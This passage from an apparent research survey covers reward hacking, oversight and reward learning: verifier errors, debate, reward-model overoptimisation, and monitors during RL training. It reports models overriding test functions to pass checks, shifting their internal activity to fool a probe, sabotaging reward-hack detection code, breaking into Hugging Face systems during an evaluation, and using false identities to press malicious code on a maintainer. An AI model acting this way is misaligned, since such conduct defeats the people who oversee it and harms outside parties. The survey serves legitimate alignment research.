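*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in one important setting, developers cannot find such errors by examining the training data more closely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a language model when an automatic check, called a verifier, accepts its response. For example, the verifier might run a program against a set of tests. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response but may also accept some wrong ones.

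Suppose a model writes two programs for the same task. Program A works on all inputs, and program B works only on small ones. The tests use small inputs, so the verifier accepts both. Now consider two possible goals:

- the user needs the program only for small inputs, so A and B are both correct;
- the user needs it for all inputs, so B is an accepted error.

The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases. Training depends only on the verdicts, so the model produces the same responses, receives the same rewards and changes in the same way. The complete training record, including every internal quantity that could be logged, has the same probability distribution under both goals. So if a monitor examines this record and raises an alarm 30% of the time when B is an error, it will also raise an alarm 30% of the time when nothing is wrong.

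Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help to find them. If two responses, A and B, are accepted and only one is wrong, the record is the same whichever it is. Any rule for labelling a response as right or wrong from that record will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct responses. Making B rarer, for example, removes errors if B is wrong but removes correct responses if A is wrong.

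The argument applies whether the verifier is a program or a person, provided that the verifier's approval is the only evidence about the goal. The theorem does not rule out success by a monitor that knows what people usually want from such programs, because that knowledge comes from outside the record.

Moya and colleagues propose audits, in which someone establishes whether a particular accepted response is correct. If one audit shows that B fails, that rules out the first goal in the example. In their experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on audits of some responses reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. The auditor has to judge correctness better than the verifier does, or the audits will only confirm the verifier's mistakes.

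A related question is how quickly feedback can settle the goal when it is informative on only a few cases. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible goals that disagree only on a fraction α of cases, with feedback there that leans one way by a margin ε (so ε = 0.1 means a 60–40 split). Elsewhere the feedback says nothing about which goal is right. After n comparisons on randomly drawn cases, the worst-case loss is at least

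(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

and γ is the value at stake in the cases where the goals disagree. If those are 1% of cases and ε is 0.1, cutting the loss to a hundredth of γ takes at least about 4,000 comparisons. If something flags the relevant cases, 230 comparisons on them are enough, although finding that many means looking through about 23,000 cases.

Gaikwad's single-author working paper has placeholders where its figures should be, and its set-up has a problem. Gaikwad describes the feedback as biased, favouring the better option 60% of the time under one goal and 40% of the time under the other. But the goals disagree about which option is better, so people choose the same option 60% of the time under both. The two records are therefore identical, and no number of comparisons, flagged or not, would distinguish the goals. The formulas make sense if people lean slightly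 towards the better option under both goals. On that reading, the result concerns weak, rare evidence, which accumulates slowly unless judges know where to look. Moya and colleagues' argument applies instead to feedback that favours the worse option, and collecting more of that feedback does not help.

### Debate

Supporters of human supervision reply that judges need not work alone. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose one system claims that a long calculation is right. The judge cannot check all of it, but the opponent can point to a line it disputes. The first system breaks that line into smaller steps, the opponent disputes one of those, and they continue until they reach a step the judge can check. An able opponent can always lead the judge to an error if the calculation is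 wrong, whereas every line can be defended if it is right.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) formalizes debate. The debaters take turns, and the system that proposes an answer has a winning strategy exactly when that answer is correct. A judge limited to computations whose time grows polynomially with the size of the problem could in principle settle any question that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists believe this class of questions is far larger than the class the judge could solve alone.

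The proof assumes that the judge decides the final step correctly, that the debaters find the winning arguments, and that the judge's standard matches the truth. But a dishonest debater may offer an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw, and theorists have designed further protocols to reduce that risk.

Most earlier theory assumes that the debaters already know the judge, but Lechner and colleagues note that real systems would have to learn what the judge accepts. They construct problems in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers but cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that, for any number d greater than 1, there are problems a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts raise the number of mistakes to the order of d × k. With d = 10 and 50 wrong verdicts, that is about 500 mistakes, ignoring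 constants. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 50 wrong labels would cause about 50 mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. These are worst cases, and debates in practice may be more forgiving, but they give reason to doubt that a mostly reliable judge is always good enough.

### How much debate helps a weaker judge

Experiments have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, using language models as judges that are weaker than the systems they judge. In debate, a proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer argues without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles, all with solutions that the researchers could check.

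The measure was macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, so a judge gains little by approving everything.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
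| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The improvement was in wrong approvals, the kind of error that Wen and colleagues saw increase.

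Elasky and colleagues suggest that two conditions explain why only some pairings benefited, though with only five pairings they treat this as a hypothesis. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling solutions apart, and the judge did much less of its own checking once the critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is convenient because a single critique takes little compute, but it also means that the long exchange on which the proofs rely added little here.

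Oversight becomes harder as the difference in capability grows. Elasky and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games, rating players on a scale like the one used in chess. At a given difference in rating, debate succeeded more often than the other three games, but success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. This is compatible with the benefit of a strong critic, because a critic more capable than the judge increases debate's advantage over no debate, while a stronger overseen system can still lower the judge's chance of being right.

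The 2026 experiment used no human judges and did not train the debaters to win. Wen and colleagues' evaluators became less reliable only after training rewarded the model for their approval. Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts might similarly learn what persuades that judge.

### Checking an answer in pieces

Assisted evaluation lets a person ask a single AI system for details and check them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which this limits the chance of accepting a false claim, however cleverly the system argues. The person accepts the claim after a set number of successful checks and rejects it if any check fails.

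Suppose each check, done properly, has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and the reviewer carries out 2% of checks wrongly. A false claim then has at most a 52% chance of surviving one check and at most a 3.8% chance of surviving five. A true claim survives all five about 90% of the time, if the system answers every question adequately. With ten checks, a false claim survives at most about 0.1% of the time and a true claim about 82%. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, and tired reviewers make more mistakes.

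The theorem requires somebody to supply both error rates, which is possible for some tasks. If a conference schedule has 200 requirements and a person checks one at random, a schedule that violates any of them has at least a 1 in 200 chance of failing the check. But Zhang and colleagues consider only claims with a definite truth value, and "this feed is good for the community" has no list of requirements to sample from. They tested the approach only with a second language model in the person's place, and the answers accepted without revision were more accurate for some tasks and pairs of models but not others.

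Evidence is mixed on whether a model's help improves people's judgment. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also cite a 2024 study of fact-checking in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

Automated reviewers can also help, but they miss things too. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave a panel of language models the code and scores that AI research agents had submitted. The panel missed 33 of 505 confirmed cases of reward hacking, or 6.5%. Other language models confirmed the cases, so the count omits any that both groups missed, and the true miss rate may be higher.

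Developers may have little choice about using such help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They argue that the volume of output alone could overwhelm human review well before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They also found no documented case of a leading laboratory using debate or similar protocols in production.

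### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine features that existing studies have only separately. It would use human judges, as Wen and colleagues did, and train systems on those judges' verdicts, with and without a critic to help. The researchers would know the answers to the tasks, but the judges could not easily work them out. The researchers would measure how often judges approve wrong outputs at several points during training, then repeat the experiment with stronger systems and the same judges. If the rate stayed flat with a critic and rose without one, this would show that debate can keep judges from approving more wrong outputs as systems improve. If it rose in both cases, designers could still learn how large a capability difference human judges can tolerate. Wen and colleagues complain that most research on assisting evaluators has not tested its methods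 on subtle, misleading errors.

Supervisors' ratings are hard to check when the goal is nuanced. A program either passes its full set of tests or fails, but nobody has such a test for whether a feed is good for a community or a chatbot is good for its users. The nearest substitute would be a slower and more expensive judgement by people with information that the original raters lacked. Researchers could, for instance, interview a random sample of users and the people around them six months later, and compare the findings with the ratings that trained the system. Disagreements would show where the ratings went wrong and how often, but agreement would not prove that the ratings tracked the true objective, since both groups could share a blind spot.

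## Whether a learned objective stays accurate when it is optimised

A reward model can mislead training even if every judgement it learned from was honest and competent. People can judge only a finite number of outputs, most of them ordinary, and the reward model has to estimate the value of the rest. Training then searches for outputs with a high predicted reward. Some of these are good, but the reward model overrates others, which may have been too rare in the data for the mistake to matter until training made them common.

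### A good predictor that makes a bad target

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example with three possible replies to one prompt. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a feature that earned approval in the preference data but does not affect quality in use.

| Reply | Starting probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Learned reward |
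|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the starting model's outputs, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. It correctly ranks reply A above reply B, and these two make up 98% of that model's outputs. The reward model would therefore look accurate to anyone testing it on past outputs. But it gives the highest reward to C, the worst of the three replies.

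Developers usually don't maximise the learned reward alone. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, they subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, because a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Training maximises

average learned reward − λ × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the output probabilities have changed. It is the average, over the replies the new policy gives, of the logarithm of each reply's new probability divided by its old one. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

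Gans works out the first and last rows of the next table, and the others follow from the same formula. The distance d is the square root of D.

| λ | Distance d | Probability of C | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.035 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 1.52 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
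| Close to 0 | 1.98 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which improves both reward and quality. Once little B is left, the only way to raise the reward is to replace A with C. Each replacement gains 0.02 in reward and loses 0.5 in quality. Between the second row and the last, the learned reward rises by 0.021 while true quality falls by more than half, so a developer who watched only the reward would see slow, steady progress.

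Gans suggests a different design for cases where users want different things or their wishes may change. Developers leave the language model unchanged, let it write several replies, and pick one with a separate scorer. This keeps more options open, but it does not remove the problem if the scorer has the same flaw. In the example, picking the highest-scoring of four replies gives an average quality of 0.84, but picking the highest-scoring of 100 gives 0.47, because the 100 replies are very likely to include C.

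In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured how the true quality of a language model's replies changes as the model is optimised against a learned reward. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. When they picked the best of several replies, the gain in true quality followed a curve of the form d(α − βd), where d measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, after which the optimised model is worse than the original. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a logarithm in place of the second d, but it still rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

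These curves are more useful as a description than as a safeguard. A developer has to know α and β to stop at the peak, and fitting them requires measurements of true quality. Gao and colleagues had those measurements because they used a model they controlled to define true quality.

### When low error ensures low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that training a reward model to a sufficiently small average error ensures low regret, provided that the data cover every situation and action. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which the reward model meets that level and the policy trained on it still has high regret.

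Both halves of the result arise because an average gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's average error is 0.01. A reply that makes up 1% of the data could then have a true reward of 0 and a predicted reward of 1, with no error anywhere else, and training to maximise predicted reward would lead the system to give that reply every time.

To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on a reply that makes up 1% of the data, the developer needs an average error of at most 0.001. If the error is at most 0.1 on every reply, regret is at most 0.2, because the learned objective can overrate the chosen reply by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1. But if the rarest reply makes up one in a million of the data, the average error has to be below one ten-millionth. A language model can produce so many different replies that no realistic dataset contains more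 than a tiny fraction of them, so the guarantee is out of reach. Fluri and colleagues also proved that similar failures remain possible when training includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

Fresh feedback changes this calculation, as it did for Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, because the new policy's outputs become part of the data. Once C makes up 23% of the replies in Gans's example, people comparing current outputs will see it often. If they recognise that C is bad, a few hundred comparisons would correct its reward.

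### Several reward models instead of one

If one reward model overrates a rare reply, another trained separately may not. Developers can train several and use the lowest score any of them gives. This is worst-case planning with a small uncertainty set, in which each reward model is one candidate for the true objective. In Gans's example, suppose a second model gives A and B the same rewards as the first but gives C only 0.40. C's lower score is then 0.40, and training settles on A. If the second model had learned the same irrelevant feature as the first, C would still score 0.64 and training would still choose it.

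*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) tested such ensembles on language models and found that they reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Reward models that did equally well on ordinary test data gave quite different scores once optimisation had moved the outputs away from that data, so disagreement between them was a useful warning. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) than when only the final stage differed. But all the members shared some errors, and the policies exploited those. Adding members from the same source would not correct such errors, just as adding human judges with the same blind spot would not remove it.

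### Penalties and rare, enormous errors

The penalty λD keeps the policy near the starting model, and in Gans's example a suitable λ raises quality from 0.743 to 0.862. Kwa and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that whether such a penalty can be relied on depends on how quickly large errors in the reward become rare. Very large errors are almost impossible when the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and rare but much more likely when it is heavy-tailed.

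Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality, and the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t² for any t above 1. This is a heavy tail. Now take a policy that behaves exactly like the starting model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives a reply whose error is above one million. The starting model gives such replies once in a trillion times. Yet D is at most

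0.001 × ln(10¹²) = 0.028,

a tiny change, while the errors add more than 1,000 to the average reward. True quality stays where it was. Looking for still larger errors makes the reward higher and can make D smaller at the same time, so no fixed λ prevents it. If the error instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with D = 0.028 could gain at most about 0.24 from it.

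Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty leads to policies with ever higher true quality. They found existing reward models consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that other sources of reward might not be.

Of the two assumptions, independence is less likely to hold. In Gans's example, every score lies between 0 and 1, so there is no heavy tail, but strong optimisation still does damage because the reply with the largest error is also the worst one. Reward hacking often has this form, because putting effort into looking good leaves less for doing the task well.

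The choice of distance measure also matters. A policy that makes a one-in-a-trillion reply a billion times more common is very close to the starting model by D, but its distance is about a million by χ², the measure used in the correlated-proxy bounds.

### Approving one step at a time

Some reward hacks take several steps, and the early steps bring no reward by themselves. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method for these cases called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). MONA trains the system to optimise over only the next step or the next few. To compensate, an overseer approves or disapproves of each step according to where it is likely to lead.

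One test environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent has to put an item in a box while a camera watches. If the agent first pushes another box in front of the camera, it can score twice. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the double score reinforces every action that led to it, including blocking the camera. With a horizon of one step, blocking the camera is rewarded only by the overseer's immediate approval, and an overseer who sees the purpose of the action will not approve it.

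In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original team's released data and then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. The first two columns below come from that data rather than from new training runs, so they confirm the published figures but don't replicate the training.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
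| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer has two classifiers, one predicting whether a step belongs to intended behaviour and the other whether it belongs to a hack. The approval is the difference between their predictions. The agent trained on this signal never hacked, but it rarely did the task. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, as Heath acknowledges, so the zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once.

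Even with an ideal overseer, MONA addresses only hacks that need several steps, not a single output that fools the overseer. The overseer must also judge each step by forecasting its results. If approval depends on how things actually turned out, the later double score re-enters the training signal and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. For a nuanced goal, the difficulty is then predicting which steps will lead to good results rather than scoring the results themselves.

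### Monitors during training

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and add a monitor that checks each output for hacking during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. In the main environment, the model wrote programs and earned 3 points if a program passed all its tests and 0.5 if it compiled. The prompt included the name of the function that would check the work, run_tests(). If the model's program defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, so an empty function earned full marks. The researchers did nothing to encourage this trick, but the model learned it in all ten unmonitored runs.

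The experiments used two kinds of monitor, a probe that read the trained model's internal activity and a larger language model that judged the trained model's programs. Either could impose a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program, but the trained model still learned to hack the reward in most runs.

The judge became less reliable as training went on. Among hacks in the judged runs, 29% came with an explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test results, compared with 5% for each in unmonitored runs. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so neither explains much by itself. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined with other judges, the original judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges that had played no part in the training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same outputs. The judges shared many of their errors,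 which is the same weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles.

With the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe would have missed anyway. Later in training, the model's internal activity changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. The penalty was enough to cause this change, even though the model had no access to the probe's workings.

To separate the amount of error from the kind of error, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Those that were right 90% or 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was similar or better. The model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot because it follows a pattern, which random mistakes lack.

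With the 90% accurate monitor, honest attempts also scored higher on average than successful hacks. A successful hack earned 3.5 points but lost 3 points nine times in ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so it averaged 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points, or 1.25 after subtracting 0.3 for false alarms. The two averages would be equal if the monitor were right 82.5% of the time.

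#### Why removing every hack was not enough

In another test, the monitor had the correct labels and discarded every confirmed hack, so the model was never trained on one. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

The explanation is that a program counted as a hack only if it both replaced the tests and failed the real ones. A program that replaced the tests but also solved the problem correctly received full reward, and training made everything in it more likely, including the replacement. Programs that tried to replace the tests but failed even their own tests also stayed in the data. The monitor discarded hacks without penalising them, so nothing in training discouraged the model from replacing tests. Once this was common, it became a full hack whenever the model could not solve the problem.

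Even a perfect record of bad results doesn't fully describe the behaviour that produces them. A label covering every replacement of the tests would have caught the habit, but whoever defined the label would have had to know in advance which part of the behaviour mattered.

#### Stronger and weaker pressure

Weak penalties did nothing to stop the hacking, and very strong ones caused some runs to collapse into worthless outputs that avoided the penalty, such as a program that returned its input unchanged. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct program and rose with the probe's score.

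Three changes worked better together: a monitor that flagged outputs more readily, easier training problems, and either a more capable judge or, for probes, discarding outputs instead of penalising them. Easier problems help because the model gets more reward from solving them honestly. On the easiest set, the model learned to hack in only 60% of unmonitored runs.

Wong and colleagues applied these changes in two more environments. In the first, the model answered patients' questions and earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reply, or half a point for agreeing with a patient who had suggested a wrong diagnosis. It learned to agree with patients even though correct answers earned more points. The improved judge reduced this agreement by 23 percentage points, to the rate seen in training without the loophole, with no measured drop in correct answers.

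The second environment rewarded short biographies for correctness, detail and quality, but counted detail twice. The model responded by inventing facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that checkers could confirm fell from 23% to 11%. The improved judge reduced this hacking by 86 percentage points, and the improved probe by only 9. The intended score, which counted all three qualities equally, also rose in the hacking runs, from 0.96 to 1.46, so a developer who relied on it would have recorded an improvement.

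Even so, they conclude that no method fully stopped reward hacking without some loss of performance. Their model was small, and they knew each loophole, so they could label the hacks and measure the monitors against those labels.

### The record in frontier models

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about reward hacks and trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training that were vulnerable to them. At about the time the model learned to use the hacks, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable did not stop the hacking, but it prevented most of the misbehaviour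 elsewhere.

The tasks were real, but the researchers had prepared the model to find the hacks, so the study is better evidence about what reward hacking leads to than about how often it happens. The study also affects how one should measure the harm from a misspecified reward, because a regret bound for the coding tasks would cover the badly written programs but not the sabotage.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured how often finished models take an opportunity to cheat. They added a file system to 21 text games and planted hacks in it, such as a hidden file with the solution or a fault in the game's code. Software recorded each time a model used a hack, so nobody had to interpret the model's behaviour. Twelve models played series of three games and hacked in 17.2% of the series on average, from 8.5% for gpt-5.4 to 28.5% for grok-4.1-fast.

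The averages combine hacks with very different rates. One model, glm-5.1, read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of the relevant series but altered them in only 5.7%. In separate experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder, which fits the effect of easier problems in training. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. In longer series, a model that had hacked once nearly always hacked again.

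Roth and colleagues counted any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even when the instructions gave only the rules of the game. Some of those cases may be closer to curiosity than to cheating. The results also describe a choice the models made after training and cannot show which part of training led to it.

Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored the runs in which the model cheated in three different ways, and did not consider the figures robust. Counting a cheated task as a success overstates what the model can do without cheating, but counting it as a failure may understate this, since the model might have solved the task legitimately.

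In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wong and colleagues say the purpose was to retrieve the answer key. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Either way, the agents were pursuing the score by means the evaluation's designers had not intended. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case the same month, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities during a cyber test to press a volunteer software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

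Wong and colleagues only suggest unchecked reward hacking as an explanation for these two incidents. Testing it would mean training two otherwise identical models, one with the exploitable tasks and one with the loopholes closed, and comparing their behaviour in the same evaluation.

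## Whether the true objective is among those planned for, and what caution costs

Worst-case planning gives a guarantee only for the objectives in its uncertainty set. Suppose the set for a recommender contains every weighting of ad revenue and engagement quality but omits the community's well-being. The system can keep its guarantee for every objective in the set and still ruin the community. Adding objectives makes such an omission less likely, but it also leaves fewer actions that are acceptable under all of them, so the system does less.

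### When no candidate resembles the true objective

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect it to work well unless some candidate reward is a reasonable approximation to the true reward. In their experiments, every candidate was a weighted sum of features. They warn that if the robot described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no candidate would be good.

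Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and the target is yellow, which a screen makes by adding red and green. The score of a yellow cell then equals the score of a red cell plus the score of a green one. If lava and grass both have negative scores, so does the target. No weights can express what the designer wants, so drawing more candidates does not help.

The method also needs a model of designers' mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple one that treats errors as independent. Real designers may make the same mistake every time, such as forgetting about bystanders. The researchers left systematic errors and experiments with human designers to future work.

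### Goals and mistakes that look the same

Systems can also infer objectives from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their errors of reasoning. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or not care and move out of habit. All three explanations can predict the same moves, so watching more games won't show which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the odd explanations are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

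If a worst-case planner's uncertainty set contains every objective that fits people's behaviour, the set includes some objectives and their opposites. A plan that gains 5 under one objective loses 5 under its opposite, so the planner cannot guarantee a gain above zero. Designers can rule out the opposites by assuming, for example, that people usually choose what they prefer, but the guarantee then depends on an assumption that people's behaviour cannot confirm.

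### What else the person could have done

A choice is evidence about someone's goals only relative to the other options they had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study robots that are wrong about what those options were. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared both infers that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

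The error can even lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. In another example, a person who wants to avoid lava can demonstrate only two routes, both long and through lava, and picks the one with slightly less. The robot wrongly assumes that the person could have chosen shorter routes with less lava instead. Since the person's route is the longest and crosses the most lava of those the robot considers, it infers that they want long routes and as much lava as possible.

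Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mistake in simulation, with 24 cases of each. The worst results came when the robot imagined a better option that the person lacked and also overlooked some of the person's real options. Regret averaged 2.06 in those cases, compared with 0.23 when the robot imagined a better option but overlooked none. Median regret was zero in both groups, so at least half the mistakes were harmless, but regret reached 24.7 in one case. The researchers suggest assuming that people have many options, to avoid overlooking real ones.

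*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends the opposite. In one example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but cannot avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have spilled less may conclude that the person wanted to spill it.

A small calculation shows how far the two recommendations conflict. Suppose the robot starts out considering the goals "keep it upright" and "spill it" equally likely. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^score, where the score is −4 times the share of coffee spilled if the goal is "keep it upright" and +4 times that share if the goal is "spill it". The person spills 75% of the coffee.

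| Amounts the robot thinks the person could have spilled | Belief in "spill it" |
|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | 95% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 88% |
| 75% or 100% (the truth) | 27% |
| Only 75% | 50% |

Adding the overlooked bad option improves the inference a little, as Freedman and colleagues would expect. Removing the options beyond the person's ability improves it much more, which supports Jonnavittula and Losey. Their proofs, which assume perfectly rational choices, show that overestimating a person's options can make a robot certain of the wrong goal, while underestimating them means at worst that the robot learns nothing. Underestimating is therefore preferable for worst-case planning, because it keeps the true goal in the set. If the robot is 95% confident in the wrong goal, a planner that samples ten candidates would miss the true one about 61% of the time.

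Jonnavittula and Losey also ran a study in which ten students taught a robot arm three tasks that they could not demonstrate properly. The robot learned the intended goals more accurately when it compared each demonstration with similar or simpler ones than when it assumed the students could have demonstrated anything. The sample was small, and the method needs tuning for each setting.

Written objectives raise the same problem. In the earlier example of inverse reward design, the designer could write "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". If her software gives her no way to mention grass, she can only write the equivalent of "ignore grass". A robot that assumes she had both options then assigns a 98% probability to her not minding grass.

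### Gaps in the correlated-proxy guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove a bound for correlated proxies that does not require listing the possible objectives. But someone has to choose the correlation r without knowing the true objective, and a wrong value can leave the true objective outside the uncertainty set. The researchers trained policies with nine values of r in four of their test environments. The table gives the true reward for some of those values.

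| Assumed r | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.2 | −113.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48.2 | 0.4 |

None of the nine values of r beat the reference policy in all four environments. Liu and colleagues advise starting with a moderate r, around 0.3 or 0.4, based on the traffic and tomato tasks. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, those values did considerably worse than the reference policy. They also suggest choosing the policy whose largest shortfall across all values of r is smallest, but they did not test this.

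In theory, a low r keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, because it increases the penalty for departing from it. The poor results at r = 0.1 are therefore hard to explain by caution alone. Training probably failed to find the most cautious policy, as with the negative worst-case scores reported earlier.

A second gap concerns situations that the reference policy never visits. The correlation does not constrain rewards there, so the worst case has no limit, and the theorem excludes any policy that visits them. Liu and colleagues left these visits out of the worst-case score they tested and reported their frequency separately. In the tomato task, the policy trained with r = 0.7 spent about 1% of its time in situations missing from the reference policy's sampled behaviour, compared with 0.001% for r = 0.4. If the worst such situation were worth −1,000 on the normalised scale, the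 visits would lower the worst-case score by about 10 with r = 0.7 and 0.01 with r = 0.4. The network that measures differences between the two policies found no such situations in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but the researchers suspect that it may miss rare ones.

The linear version, which assumes known features, lost its positive worst-case scores when the researchers used the features of the true reward. These included commuting time in the traffic task and political cost in the pandemic task. The general version hardly changed in the same test. The insulin simulator offers many measures of health, but Liu and colleagues say they could not choose a sensible combination without medical expertise. Designers of a system with a nuanced goal may likewise not know which features matter.

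### When the reference policy is itself learned

Reference policies have their own uncertainty. Developers of a language model usually have no formula for how trusted people behave, so they use a model trained to predict that behaviour as the reference policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that a capable system kept close to such a model may still act unlike the people the model imitates.

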